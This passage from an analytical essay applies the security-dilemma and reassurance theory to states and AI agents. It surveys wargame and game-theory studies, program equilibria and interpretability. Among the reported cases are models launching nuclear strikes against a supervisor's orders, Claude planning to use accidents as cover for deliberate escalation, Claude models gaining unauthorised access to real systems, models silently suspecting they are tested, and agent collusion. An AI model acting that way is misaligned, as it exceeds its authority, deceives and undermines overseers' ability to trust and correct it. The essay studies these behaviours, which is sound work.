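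Even if Russia's motive was preventive, it is also unclear what Russia was trying to prevent. It may have feared that a Ukraine aligned with the West would one day help to attack it, or that it would lose its hold over a country it wanted to control, as in the example of the declining state and the disputed province. In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces. Both fit a fear of losing control better than a fear of attack. Russia's demand in December 2021 for a legal guarantee that NATO would take no new members fits a fear of attack, though a greedy state looking for a pretext might have demanded the same.

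*Plan Z*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, takes a more promising approach. It identifies four issues on which the two accounts make different predictions and checks each one. It concludes that the evidence on all four is hard to reconcile with a Russia that mainly sought security. Finland offers a similar check. It joined NATO in April 2023 and roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, but Russia treated this as far less of an emergency than Ukraine. Walt's side can answer that Russia's army was busy by then, and that Ukraine matters more to Russia's defence than Finland does. That is possible, but it requires Russia's fears to be very selective.

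On balance, the evidence suggests that Russia was at least partly greedy. It may also have been insecure, which would make the choice between deterrence and reassurance that Glaser described in Foreign Affairs even harder. But if Russia was even partly greedy, this was not a war between two security seekers. And even if Russia wanted only safety, it would be a poor example of full rationality, because it expected to win within days and the war went on for years.

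### What the record of wars can't show

Historians infer a state's motives largely from its behaviour, and then use those motives to explain the behaviour. Anyone who treats an attack as proof of greed will never find a war between two security seekers, because whichever state started the war will count as greedy. But nearly every attacker claims to have acted in self-defence, and a historian who accepts such claims will find security seekers everywhere. Private papers from before the war help, but officials aren't always candid when they write to each other, and historians still disagree about motives in 1914 although the files have been open for a century.

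Coding errors matter more than usual here because there are so few cases. If every one of Reiter's 67 wars had exactly one greedy side, and historians mistook a greedy state for a security seeker one time in ten, they would find six or seven wars between security seekers although none had occurred. That is more than anyone has seriously proposed, so one doubtful case in Korea can't establish that such wars happen. Historians may also make the opposite error, so the lack of a better case doesn't establish that such wars never happen.

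Counting wars also misses the cases in which reassurance worked, because those ended in peace. Suppose that there are 100 tense relationships, 20 of them between two security seekers, and that 5 per cent of these 20 end in war, against 25 per cent of the others. That produces one war between security seekers and 20 other wars. Now suppose that only four of the 100 are between security seekers, and that 25 per cent of every kind end in war. That produces one war between security seekers and 24 others. The two lists of wars look almost the same, even though security seekers nearly always avoid fighting each other in the first case and their good intentions make no difference in the second.

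Telling these worlds apart requires knowing how many pairs of security seekers stayed at peace, and why. Argentina and Brazil show how hard that is. Both had military governments and unsafeguarded nuclear programmes in the 1970s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In the 1980s their new civilian presidents visited each other's secret enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect them. Nobody can say whether these small steps, which look like a textbook case of reassurance, prevented a war, because the two countries had not fought each other since the 1850s and might have stayed at peace anyway.

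## How do AI agents behave in games of trust and simulated crises?

Since 2024, researchers have put AI agents into simulated crises and games much like those they use to study people. The agents are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Each receives a written description of its situation and responds with a decision, often with its reasons. Those reasons are useful evidence, but they may not describe how the model actually reached its choice.

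An experimenter can set a person's type more easily than an AI agent's. At Purdue, Yoder and Haynes made students greedy by paying them to exploit others. A language model gains nothing from dollars or points, so an experimenter can only describe the payoffs and see whether the model acts as if it wanted them. Training may already have given the model a habit of cooperating, and its training text includes histories and novels in which leaders threaten each other. When two agents fight, they may be responding rationally to danger, misjudging it as people do, or imitating the leaders in those texts.

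### Nuclear crises between models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated to some degree, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' stated reasons were about deterrence or the advantage of striking first. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training once produced the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning, which is hard to interpret as rational fear. Rivera and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that the models may have picked up a bias from academic work on international relations, most of which analyses how states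 escalate.

Newer models have not clearly done better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Some took catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for, such as launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning didn't prevent this.

The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, each side assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced its own intentions and then chose an action without seeing the rival's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

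In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random accident built into the game escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of actions.

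Claude's announcements matched its actions 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When little was at stake, Claude's match rate was 84 per cent. But in 70 per cent of the cases where it chose a mid-level action, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced. This resembles the bluff in Kydd's reassurance game, whether or not Claude planned it. Claude gave up little by keeping its word early on, so a rival could learn little from that about what Claude would do later.

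Payne's records also show how well the models predicted each other's next moves. On the ladder of actions, which ran from −95 to 1,000 points, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression by 55 points on average, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude's errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. The three models therefore don't share a tendency to overestimate threats, so exaggerated threats can't be the general explanation for their fighting. However, a model can correctly predict an attack without identifying whether greed or fear motivates it.

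GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario set a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost every game against the other models and used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games. It used them in every game that had a deadline, and won 75 per cent of those it played against the other models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played through a 40-turn crisis over an alliance without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them slowly lost territory. In a different scenario, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

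### Did these agents want only to be safe?

The rules of Payne's game make it a poor test of security seekers. One state was always the aggressor, and whatever territory one side gained, the other lost. The more forceful action usually won territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Two states that wanted only to be left alone had no outcome they could both aim for. The models' refusal to make concessions is less surprising under these rules, because conceding usually meant losing territory.

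The scenario about fear of a first strike comes closer to a security dilemma, but its prompt supplies much of the reasoning. The leader is told that the rival may launch within hours, that whoever strikes first will probably survive, and that failing to act first means certain destruction. A fully rational leader who believed this would strike. In one such game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and chose to de-escalate. So the prompt didn't fully determine the result, but a model that did strike was following its briefing, and its choice is weak evidence of how it would judge a rival on its own.

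The accidents in Payne's games matter more for Kydd's argument. When a nuclear-level action went further than a leader had chosen, only that leader knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. A rival that treated an accident as deliberate was making a reasonable inference, much like Athens and Sparta in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. But the AI models also considered using their own accidents as cover. Claude, for example, wrote that its rival might see an accidental escalation as part of a calculated strategy, which would help disguise the deliberate nuclear posturing Claude planned next. A security seeker would normally want to clear up the mistake.

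A larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios and asked each version of a question five times. In the crisis scenarios, no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers, although nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent. One of the eight models, GPT-5.2, had used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament.

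Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of individual decisions. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 20 turns would use them in about a third of its games, which is still only about half of GPT-5.2's rate. The rest of the gap probably comes from having a live opponent that escalates too, and from rules and prompts that reward winning. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, so their models never had to respond to a rival's reaction.

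Some of the models' answers look like those of a wary security seeker. When Jensen and colleagues allowed models to reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. They could not give this answer when they had to choose between cooperating and refusing.

The country a model advised made a large difference to how often it chose nuclear options. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This could reflect sound reasoning, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Of the answers for China that the researchers read closely, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models could also have been imitating what people write about North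 Korea.

An informal test of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in November 2026 is harder to explain by doctrine. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi 2026), the model had to decide whether to save 1,000 civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Playing the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs. Playing China in the same situation, it never struck the United States in 12 runs. The wording was otherwise the same, so the names of the countries must have changed the model's choices, though 12 runs are few and the larger Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. Trust played no part, because the model was told that the enemy was about to fire.

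In some wargames, a language model also acts as umpire, deciding the result of each move. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) warns that the umpire may then cause escalation, whatever the players want. Payne's game avoided this by using fixed rules to determine results. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows the source of the escalation.

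### Simple games with stated payoffs

The agents' intended goals are easier to see in simpler games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (May 2026), Chupilkin had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play what he calls a repeated security dilemma. In each period, an agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. Each model played 20 games in each version. The table gives the percentage that ended in war.

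| Model | Two agents, unknown end | Three agents | Known end after 10 periods | Two agents with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

These agents were not security seekers either. The prompt ranked attacking a peaceful partner as the best outcome, ahead of mutual peace, so both agents had the preferences of greedy actors. In a single period, such an actor should attack no matter what it expects the other to do. GPT-5 often gave a worst-case reason: "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". That looks like the error Brooks found in some realists, but here carefully calculating the odds would have led to the same choice.

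Claude Sonnet's record of peace may be rational too. The prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up across periods. If they do, and nobody knows when the game will end, even a greedy actor may prefer a long peace to one successful attack. Claude interpreted the game this way, describing a stream of second-best outcomes that an attack would cut short. This reasoning no longer held when the prompt specified which period was last, because a greedy actor has no reason to hold back at the end and its partner can foresee this. Every game then ended in war, three quarters of them in the first period.

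Most of the drop in wars in the version with messages came before the agents could have read any reassurance. Each message became visible only in the next period, but 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first period. Without messages, 51 of 80 games had ended in war in the first period. Perhaps the agents expected that talking would help later, or perhaps a prompt that mentions messages makes cooperation seem more natural. In 27 of the 34 wars only one side attacked, so the other had trusted a partner that exploited it.

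Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperation rates in games of this kind ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, though those two models faced different sets of opponents, which may explain some of the difference. Among the larger models that played against the same fixed strategies, the rate was 48 per cent for GPT-5.4, 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

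Gemini 3 Pro played like a greedy actor that understands Kydd's game. It cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of ten, then always defected in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, although the stated payoffs made defection the better choice. It may have failed to reason ahead, or it may have had a goal other than points. In the second case, we can't tell from a payoff table whether an AI agent is greedy.

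After a partner defected, Opus 4.6 cooperated in the next round only 4.5 per cent of the time, and the related Gemini 3 Flash only 0.3 per cent. If those rates stayed constant in a long game, Opus 4.6 would cooperate about once in 22 rounds and Gemini 3 Flash about once in 330. *SODE* (2026) reports a similarly sharp drop in some models' cooperation after a betrayal. A single misread action could trap agents like these in mutual defection for a long time.

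Models' behaviour also changes from one version to the next. In Affonso's results, cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A company that replaces one agent with a newer one may therefore change its type without knowing it.

### Stag hunts

Stag hunts test Kydd's argument better than prisoner's dilemmas because their payoffs are those of security seekers. In the stag hunt in *NetworkGames* (2025), two agents get 5 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner will cooperate is above one third. The agents cooperated 53 per cent of the time, so against an average partner cooperation would have earned 2.6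 points and defection 2.1.

The agents that defected were, on average, too pessimistic, like many of the players at Purdue. But the experimenters had also assigned the agents personalities, and agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated more than those with a "thinking" one, so at least part of the shortfall in cooperation came from the assigned personalities.

A stag hunt gets harder as more agents join. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents each get 10 if they all hunt the stag. An agent that hunts hare gets 3, and one that hunts the stag when any other agent doesn't gets nothing. If the agents decide independently, one should hunt the stag only if it thinks each of the other three is at least 67 per cent likely to do so.

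*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that four agents from different model families never coordinated in a stag hunt without messages. Agents from the same family cooperated 52 per cent of the time without messages, and this rose to 100 per cent when each could send a one-word message. The failures without messages look like the stag hunt's worse equilibrium, which Kydd set aside as unrealistic for actors that trust each other. The result supports Kydd for agents from the same family that can exchange messages, but not for agents from different families that can't.

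### How much depends on wording and roles?

Language models often change their choices when only the wording of a game changes, which a fully rational agent would not do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) took realistic stories based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma and added the numerical payoffs. Across 14 models, choices that maximised the players' total payoff became about 11 percentage points less common. Given only the payoffs and no story, most models defected in prisoner's dilemmas.

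In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), agents often reversed their behaviour when the researchers translated a prisoner's dilemma from English into Vietnamese. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't affect a rational choice either. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests this with ten such scales, and warns that a cooperation rate from a single set of payoffs may reflect the scale and framing instead of a stable trait.

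The clearest evidence of role-playing comes from a game called Harmony, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), researchers told some agents to be selfish and let them exchange messages in ordinary language. These agents cooperated 97 per cent of the time when they ran on GPT-4o, 83 per cent on DeepSeek-V3, 57 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 per cent on Mistral Large. The Mistral agents seem to have acted out the word "selfish" even though this lowered their own payoffs.

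This complicates any test of security seekers, because an agent told to be peaceful may cooperate only because the word suggests it, without weighing the danger. A real security seeker would defect if its partner was probably greedy. In the same study, pairs of agents told to be cooperative cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time in every single-round game.

### The experiment that is missing

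No published study appears to have had two language-model agents with known security-seeking goals play Kydd's reassurance game. The nearest experiments each lack an essential part of that setup. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), an agent plays a trust game with partners whose types it can't see, including exploiters, but the agent isn't a language model. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) lets language models send messages that misstate their next move, but the messages are cheap talk. Chupilkin leaves private information and costly signals to future work.

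The experiment would be easy to build from the one at Purdue. Each agent would receive either the security seeker's or the greedy actor's payoffs, stated as outcomes to aim for, without words such as "peaceful" or "selfish". It would know the chance that its partner was a security seeker, but not the partner's type. If that chance were one third and the first-round stake were 1, security seekers should cooperate in the first round and greedy agents should defect. If the stake were 3 instead, both types should defect.

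Before this, each agent should play one round with a partner whose type it knows. An agent with a security seeker's payoffs should cooperate with another security seeker and defect against a greedy actor. If it cooperates with both, it doesn't have a security seeker's preferences, and its later choices would be weak evidence for or against Kydd's argument.

Between rounds, the agents should also state how likely they think it is that their partner is a security seeker. If the partner is a simple program, the agent can be told that the security-seeking version cooperates first 80 per cent of the time and the greedy version 20 per cent. After a cooperative move, the agent's estimate should then rise from 33 to 67 per cent. An agent that stopped at 45 per cent would show the kind of pessimism Yoder and Haynes found in people, and uncertainty about how the partner would play couldn't explain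 it.

The researchers could then repeat the game with the same numbers but present it differently, perhaps as a trade agreement, as a nuclear crisis, and with neutral letters instead of a story. The three explanations for fighting predict different results.

| Explanation for fighting | If trust or the stake changes | If only the story changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational fear | Choices change where Kydd's theory predicts | No change |
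| Bias in judgement | Choices change, but at the wrong levels of trust or stake | Little change |
| A learned role | Little change | Large change |

Each version would need many runs. In the crisis scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions, so the same game between two agents could easily end in war on one run and peace on another.

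## Which account better describes AI agents that deal with one another?

Kydd's argument may suit AI agents better than it suits states. The best reason to think so is that a computer program can give others a complete description of how it will decide, in the form of its code, which a government can't do. The main difficulty is that most of today's AI agents run on language models, which nobody can read in this way.

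### Programs that read each other's code

Two greedy actors in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used so far, should both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated. But suppose each actor instead submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a very short program of this kind, taken from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

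If both actors submit this program, both programs cooperate and each actor gets 1. If only one actor submits it, the program defects and the other actor gets 0 at best. So neither gains by switching, even though the game has only one round and nobody can punish a cheat afterwards.

Kydd's security seekers have to convince each other of their motives. Here both actors are greedy, and both may know it, but their motives don't matter because each can see what the other's program will do. The code works like a binding promise, which states under anarchy lack.

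Tennenholtz's program is fragile because one extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies sturdier programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. A guarded program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other will cooperate. A lenient program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect.

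Two copies of the guarded program cooperate with each other, as long as the length limit is high enough. This is counterintuitive, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof about the other. When Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, some 95 per cent expected both copies to defect. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says, roughly, that if a system of logic can show that having a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So the proof exists, and both programs find it.

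By the same reasoning, two copies of the lenient program defect, because a proof that both will defect would cause both to defect. The program never exploits anyone, yet it ends up in conflict with its own copy.

Critch and colleagues suggest that greater openness could lead two institutions to defect if they had been cooperating mainly because they didn't understand each other. They advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to consider adopting guarded policies first. Kydd is optimistic because evidence about motives, on average, raises a rational observer's trust in security seekers. Evidence about the other side's next move can have a different effect, because that move may depend on what each side has learned.

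Readable code is also an advantage when dealing with guarded programs. They cooperate with many kinds of program besides their own copies, but only if they can verify that the other program will cooperate. They won't cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled to verify, even if it is peaceful.

### Can language models play this way?

Language models can predict fairly well how a strategy will behave from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and still 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

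They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, play ten successive matches by writing programs that could read each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not score much better than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the kinds of agent that scored well became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either deceivers or non-deceivers could sustain itself. In a harder game, where agents collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. Visible code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. An earlier study they cite found that learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation.

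The programs read each other's code most in the first match and much less after that. The models instead adapted their programs between matches to what they had seen the opponent do. So even though these agents could see the other side's plans, they came to rely largely on its past behavior, as governments do.

### Proving one's type

An agent might also be able to prove what it wants. In the earlier example where 40 of every 100 actors are security seekers, trust is 0.4 and everyone defects. If every actor could verifiably disclose its type, all the security seekers would do so, since they could then cooperate with each other. Greedy actors would gain nothing by disclosing theirs, but their silence would reveal their type. Kydd's point applies fully here, since a rational observer suspects an actor that could easily have shown its motives but didn't. In the 16 of every 100 meetings that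 pair two security seekers, both would cooperate.

Sometimes, though, an actor can't prove its strength without also revealing a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries disputing a territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, but inspectors sent to verify this would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Suppose that the territory is worth 1, that a strong army would win a war 70 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. If country 1 thinks the army is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, its best offer is 0.2, which country 2 would accept only if its army were weak.

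A strong country 2 fights instead, and expects 0.6. If it let the inspectors in, it would receive an offer of 0.6 but also suffer an attack on its weak point. So it keeps them out, and the countries fight a war that leaves both worse off than a deal would.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2 commits to reveal everything only if country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

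AI agents could face the same difficulty. A longer version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) points out that an agent that shares all its neural network's parameters may expose information that a rival can exploit. One remedy is partial disclosure. If country 2 could prove its army's strength without showing its weak point, it would not need conditions. An inspector both sides trust could do this for AI agents by examining a model in private and reporting only the result.

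A program can also choose its move by simulating the other program. In one design, the program cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two copies of this program always cooperate, and the small probability stops them from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and the program cooperates with one that always defects in only 5 per cent of games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) relates such programs to repeated play, with each simulation standing in for an earlier round.

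However, simulation fails if a program can detect when it is being simulated. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that such a program could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

### Many small dealings

Agents that can't prove anything about themselves can still deal with each other repeatedly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that cooperation may become stable when a game repeats or when the players link it to similar games. Software agents can divide their dealings into much smaller parts than states can. An agent that rents computing power and pays by the minute can lose only a minute's payment to a cheat, whereas one that pays a year in advance can lose the whole sum.

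In Kydd's two-round game, splitting the later stake into 1,000 parts instead of ten lowers the smallest convincing first stake only from 1.1*t* to about 1.001*t*. Very small dealings therefore do little to reduce the stake an actor needs to prove its type, but they make its type matter less because no single betrayal does much harm.

This works only if an agent that cheats can't return under a new name, and only for things that the agents can hand over in small parts, which excludes a password or a customer database.

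### What does an AI agent's record reveal?

DiGiovanni and Clifton said the abilities in their models were beyond the systems of the time, and language models still fall well short of them. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by its developer in training, and nobody can yet work out its strategy by reading them. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a language model wrote a readable program for each match. Its opponent could learn what that program would do, but not what the language model would write next.

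Interpretability researchers try to explain how models work inside. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but has moved towards work that can help with safety sooner, partly because models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

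Some recent findings are more encouraging. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, are easier to describe and predict than most researchers had assumed. But describing each neuron falls far short of proving what the whole model will do in a crisis.

For now, agents must judge each other mostly by their conduct. In some ways an AI agent's conduct is better evidence than a state's. A developer can put copies of the same model through thousands of simulated crises, while nobody can rerun July 1914 with the same German government. Copies of a model also share parameters, so one copy's conduct is some evidence of how the others would behave.

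This evidence is limited because good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Lindsey reports that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had earlier trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, and the model then misbehaved less on that test but no less on separate audits. Good behaviour in a test may also not show how a model would act outside it, because models may suspect that they are being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6.

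A long record doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that 70 of 100 agents are security seekers and that each greedy agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of its dealings. A greedy agent has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 dealings without misbehaving, so a clean record of that length raises the chance that an agent is a security seeker from 70 to about 98 per cent. But if half of the greedy agents misbehave only in situations unlike any of those 60, the same record raises that chance to only about 82 per cent, and a thousand more dealings of the same kind would leave it there. Observers need evidence from more varied situations, especially ones where an agent could gain a lot by cheating.

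Kydd thought a state's ideology was useful evidence because it shapes behaviour in many settings at once. Something similar may be true of models. Anthropic found that the effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that act admirably carried over to quite different situations. If this holds up, other agents could learn more about a model from what principles its developer taught it, and how, than from many routine dealings with it. The developer would have to let someone verify the training, though, since it could give the same description whether or not it was true. The evidence would also apply to only one version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character.

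### Speed and clients

Gradual reassurance takes time, and it may fail between AI agents when checking a signal takes longer than exploiting a mistake. If inspectors need a day to examine a model and an attack on a computer network takes ten minutes, an agent that waits may lose before the inspection ends. Where striking first brings a large advantage, the agents may never reach the second round of Kydd's game. Speed alone need not prevent reassurance, because agents can exchange signals as quickly as they can attack.

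People may also be too slow to step in. Critch and colleagues mention the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a case in which automated systems may have surprised their designers. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash shows how little time the owners of such systems might have to stop a security dilemma, though it wasn't one itself, because the trading programs weren't trying to harm one another.

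AI agents also usually act for someone else. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training every agent to be generous is not enough, because an agent that manages someone's money shouldn't give it away, and one that negotiates contracts shouldn't split the difference when it could get a better deal. An agent's type in any dealing therefore depends on its client's aims as well as its training, since even a peaceful model can serve a greedy client.

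This makes it harder for an agent to prove it can be trusted, because it might show that its model is trustworthy and receive new instructions a minute later. The state in the preventive-war example had reason to fear what its neighbour's government might want in ten years. An AI agent could have the same worry about what the other agent's client might want within hours. A proof would have to cover the instructions as well as the model, and bind the client for as long as the deal lasts.

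Clients may not want their agents to trust each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as a danger alongside conflict and failures of coordination. If two sellers' agents reassure each other that neither will cut prices, they escape a prisoner's dilemma at the customers' expense.

### Agents that are neither rational nor biased as people are

On Kydd's argument, only greed or biased judgement can explain conflict. Some AI agents may fit neither explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It attributes the incidents to lapses in security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

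Motivated reasoning is a familiar human bias, but fixation on a narrow task is harder to classify. An agent with this fixation isn't afraid of its neighbour and needn't want anything the neighbour has. It may cooperate a hundred times because its tasks never gave it a reason not to, then break into a neighbour's system when a task seems to require it. Its earlier cooperation would be sincere in a sense, but a poor guide to how it will behave on the next task.

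Anthropic researchers have also asked whether AIs might fail by being a "hot mess", taking actions that further no goal. A costly signal reveals an actor's type only if the actor weighs what it would give up, and an erratic agent may send such a signal by chance or ignore one it receives. Reassurance would do little good with either kind of agent, so it would be more useful to limit what the agent can reach.

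Someone has to impose limits of this kind, and with AI agents someone often can. A company that runs an online marketplace can reverse a payment or shut out an agent that cheats, and the cheated client can go to court. Agents in such a marketplace don't operate under anarchy, as states do, so their security dilemma is much weaker. The dilemma returns when agents act for rival governments or for criminals no court can reach.

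### Where each account fits

| Agents and setting | Account that fits better | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, readable programs that nobody can change after inspection | Kydd's conclusion, even for greedy actors | Each can verify what the other will do |
| Language-model agents in many small, reversible dealings | Kydd's | A betrayal gains little and ends a useful relationship |
| Language-model agents of rival organisations, where one attack could be decisive | That of Kydd's critics | A good record says too little, and checking may take too long |
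| Agents fixed on a narrow task, or erratic ones | Neither | They may not respond to reassurance |

Most dealings between AI agents today are probably small and reversible, but a rare decisive attack would cause the gravest losses. Where such an attack is possible, Jervis's and Rosato's doubts about how much conduct reveals an actor's intentions apply to present language models at least as strongly as to states. Simulations of nuclear crises with models as players are weak evidence for this, because the rules and prompts often pushed the models towards escalation. Stronger evidence is that some alignment training carries over badly from one setting to another.

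Better inspection could change the judgement. Suppose that trust is 10 per cent, and that an inspector passes 99 per cent of security seekers and 1 per cent of greedy agents. A pass would raise trust to about 92 per cent, which is just enough even for an actor that would lose 10 by cooperating alone. If the inspector passed 10 per cent of greedy agents, trust would reach about 52 per cent. The inspector would have to keep its error rate near 1 per cent even for high-stakes situations that were absent from the model's training, and for models that were trying to hide their aims.

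Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a step in this direction with a method that puts a model's internal activity into words. When AI agents audited a deliberately misaligned model as a test, those that used the method did better than those that used other tools. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a rival would rarely grant without something like conditional disclosure.

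Experiments could also count against Kydd's account. Suppose agents with known security-seeking goals could read each other's programs and had time to check them. If they still fought about as often as agents that couldn't read them, the account would fail under the conditions that should favor it most. If they stopped fighting, the next question would be whether they stayed peaceful when the stakes were much higher than any they had faced before.
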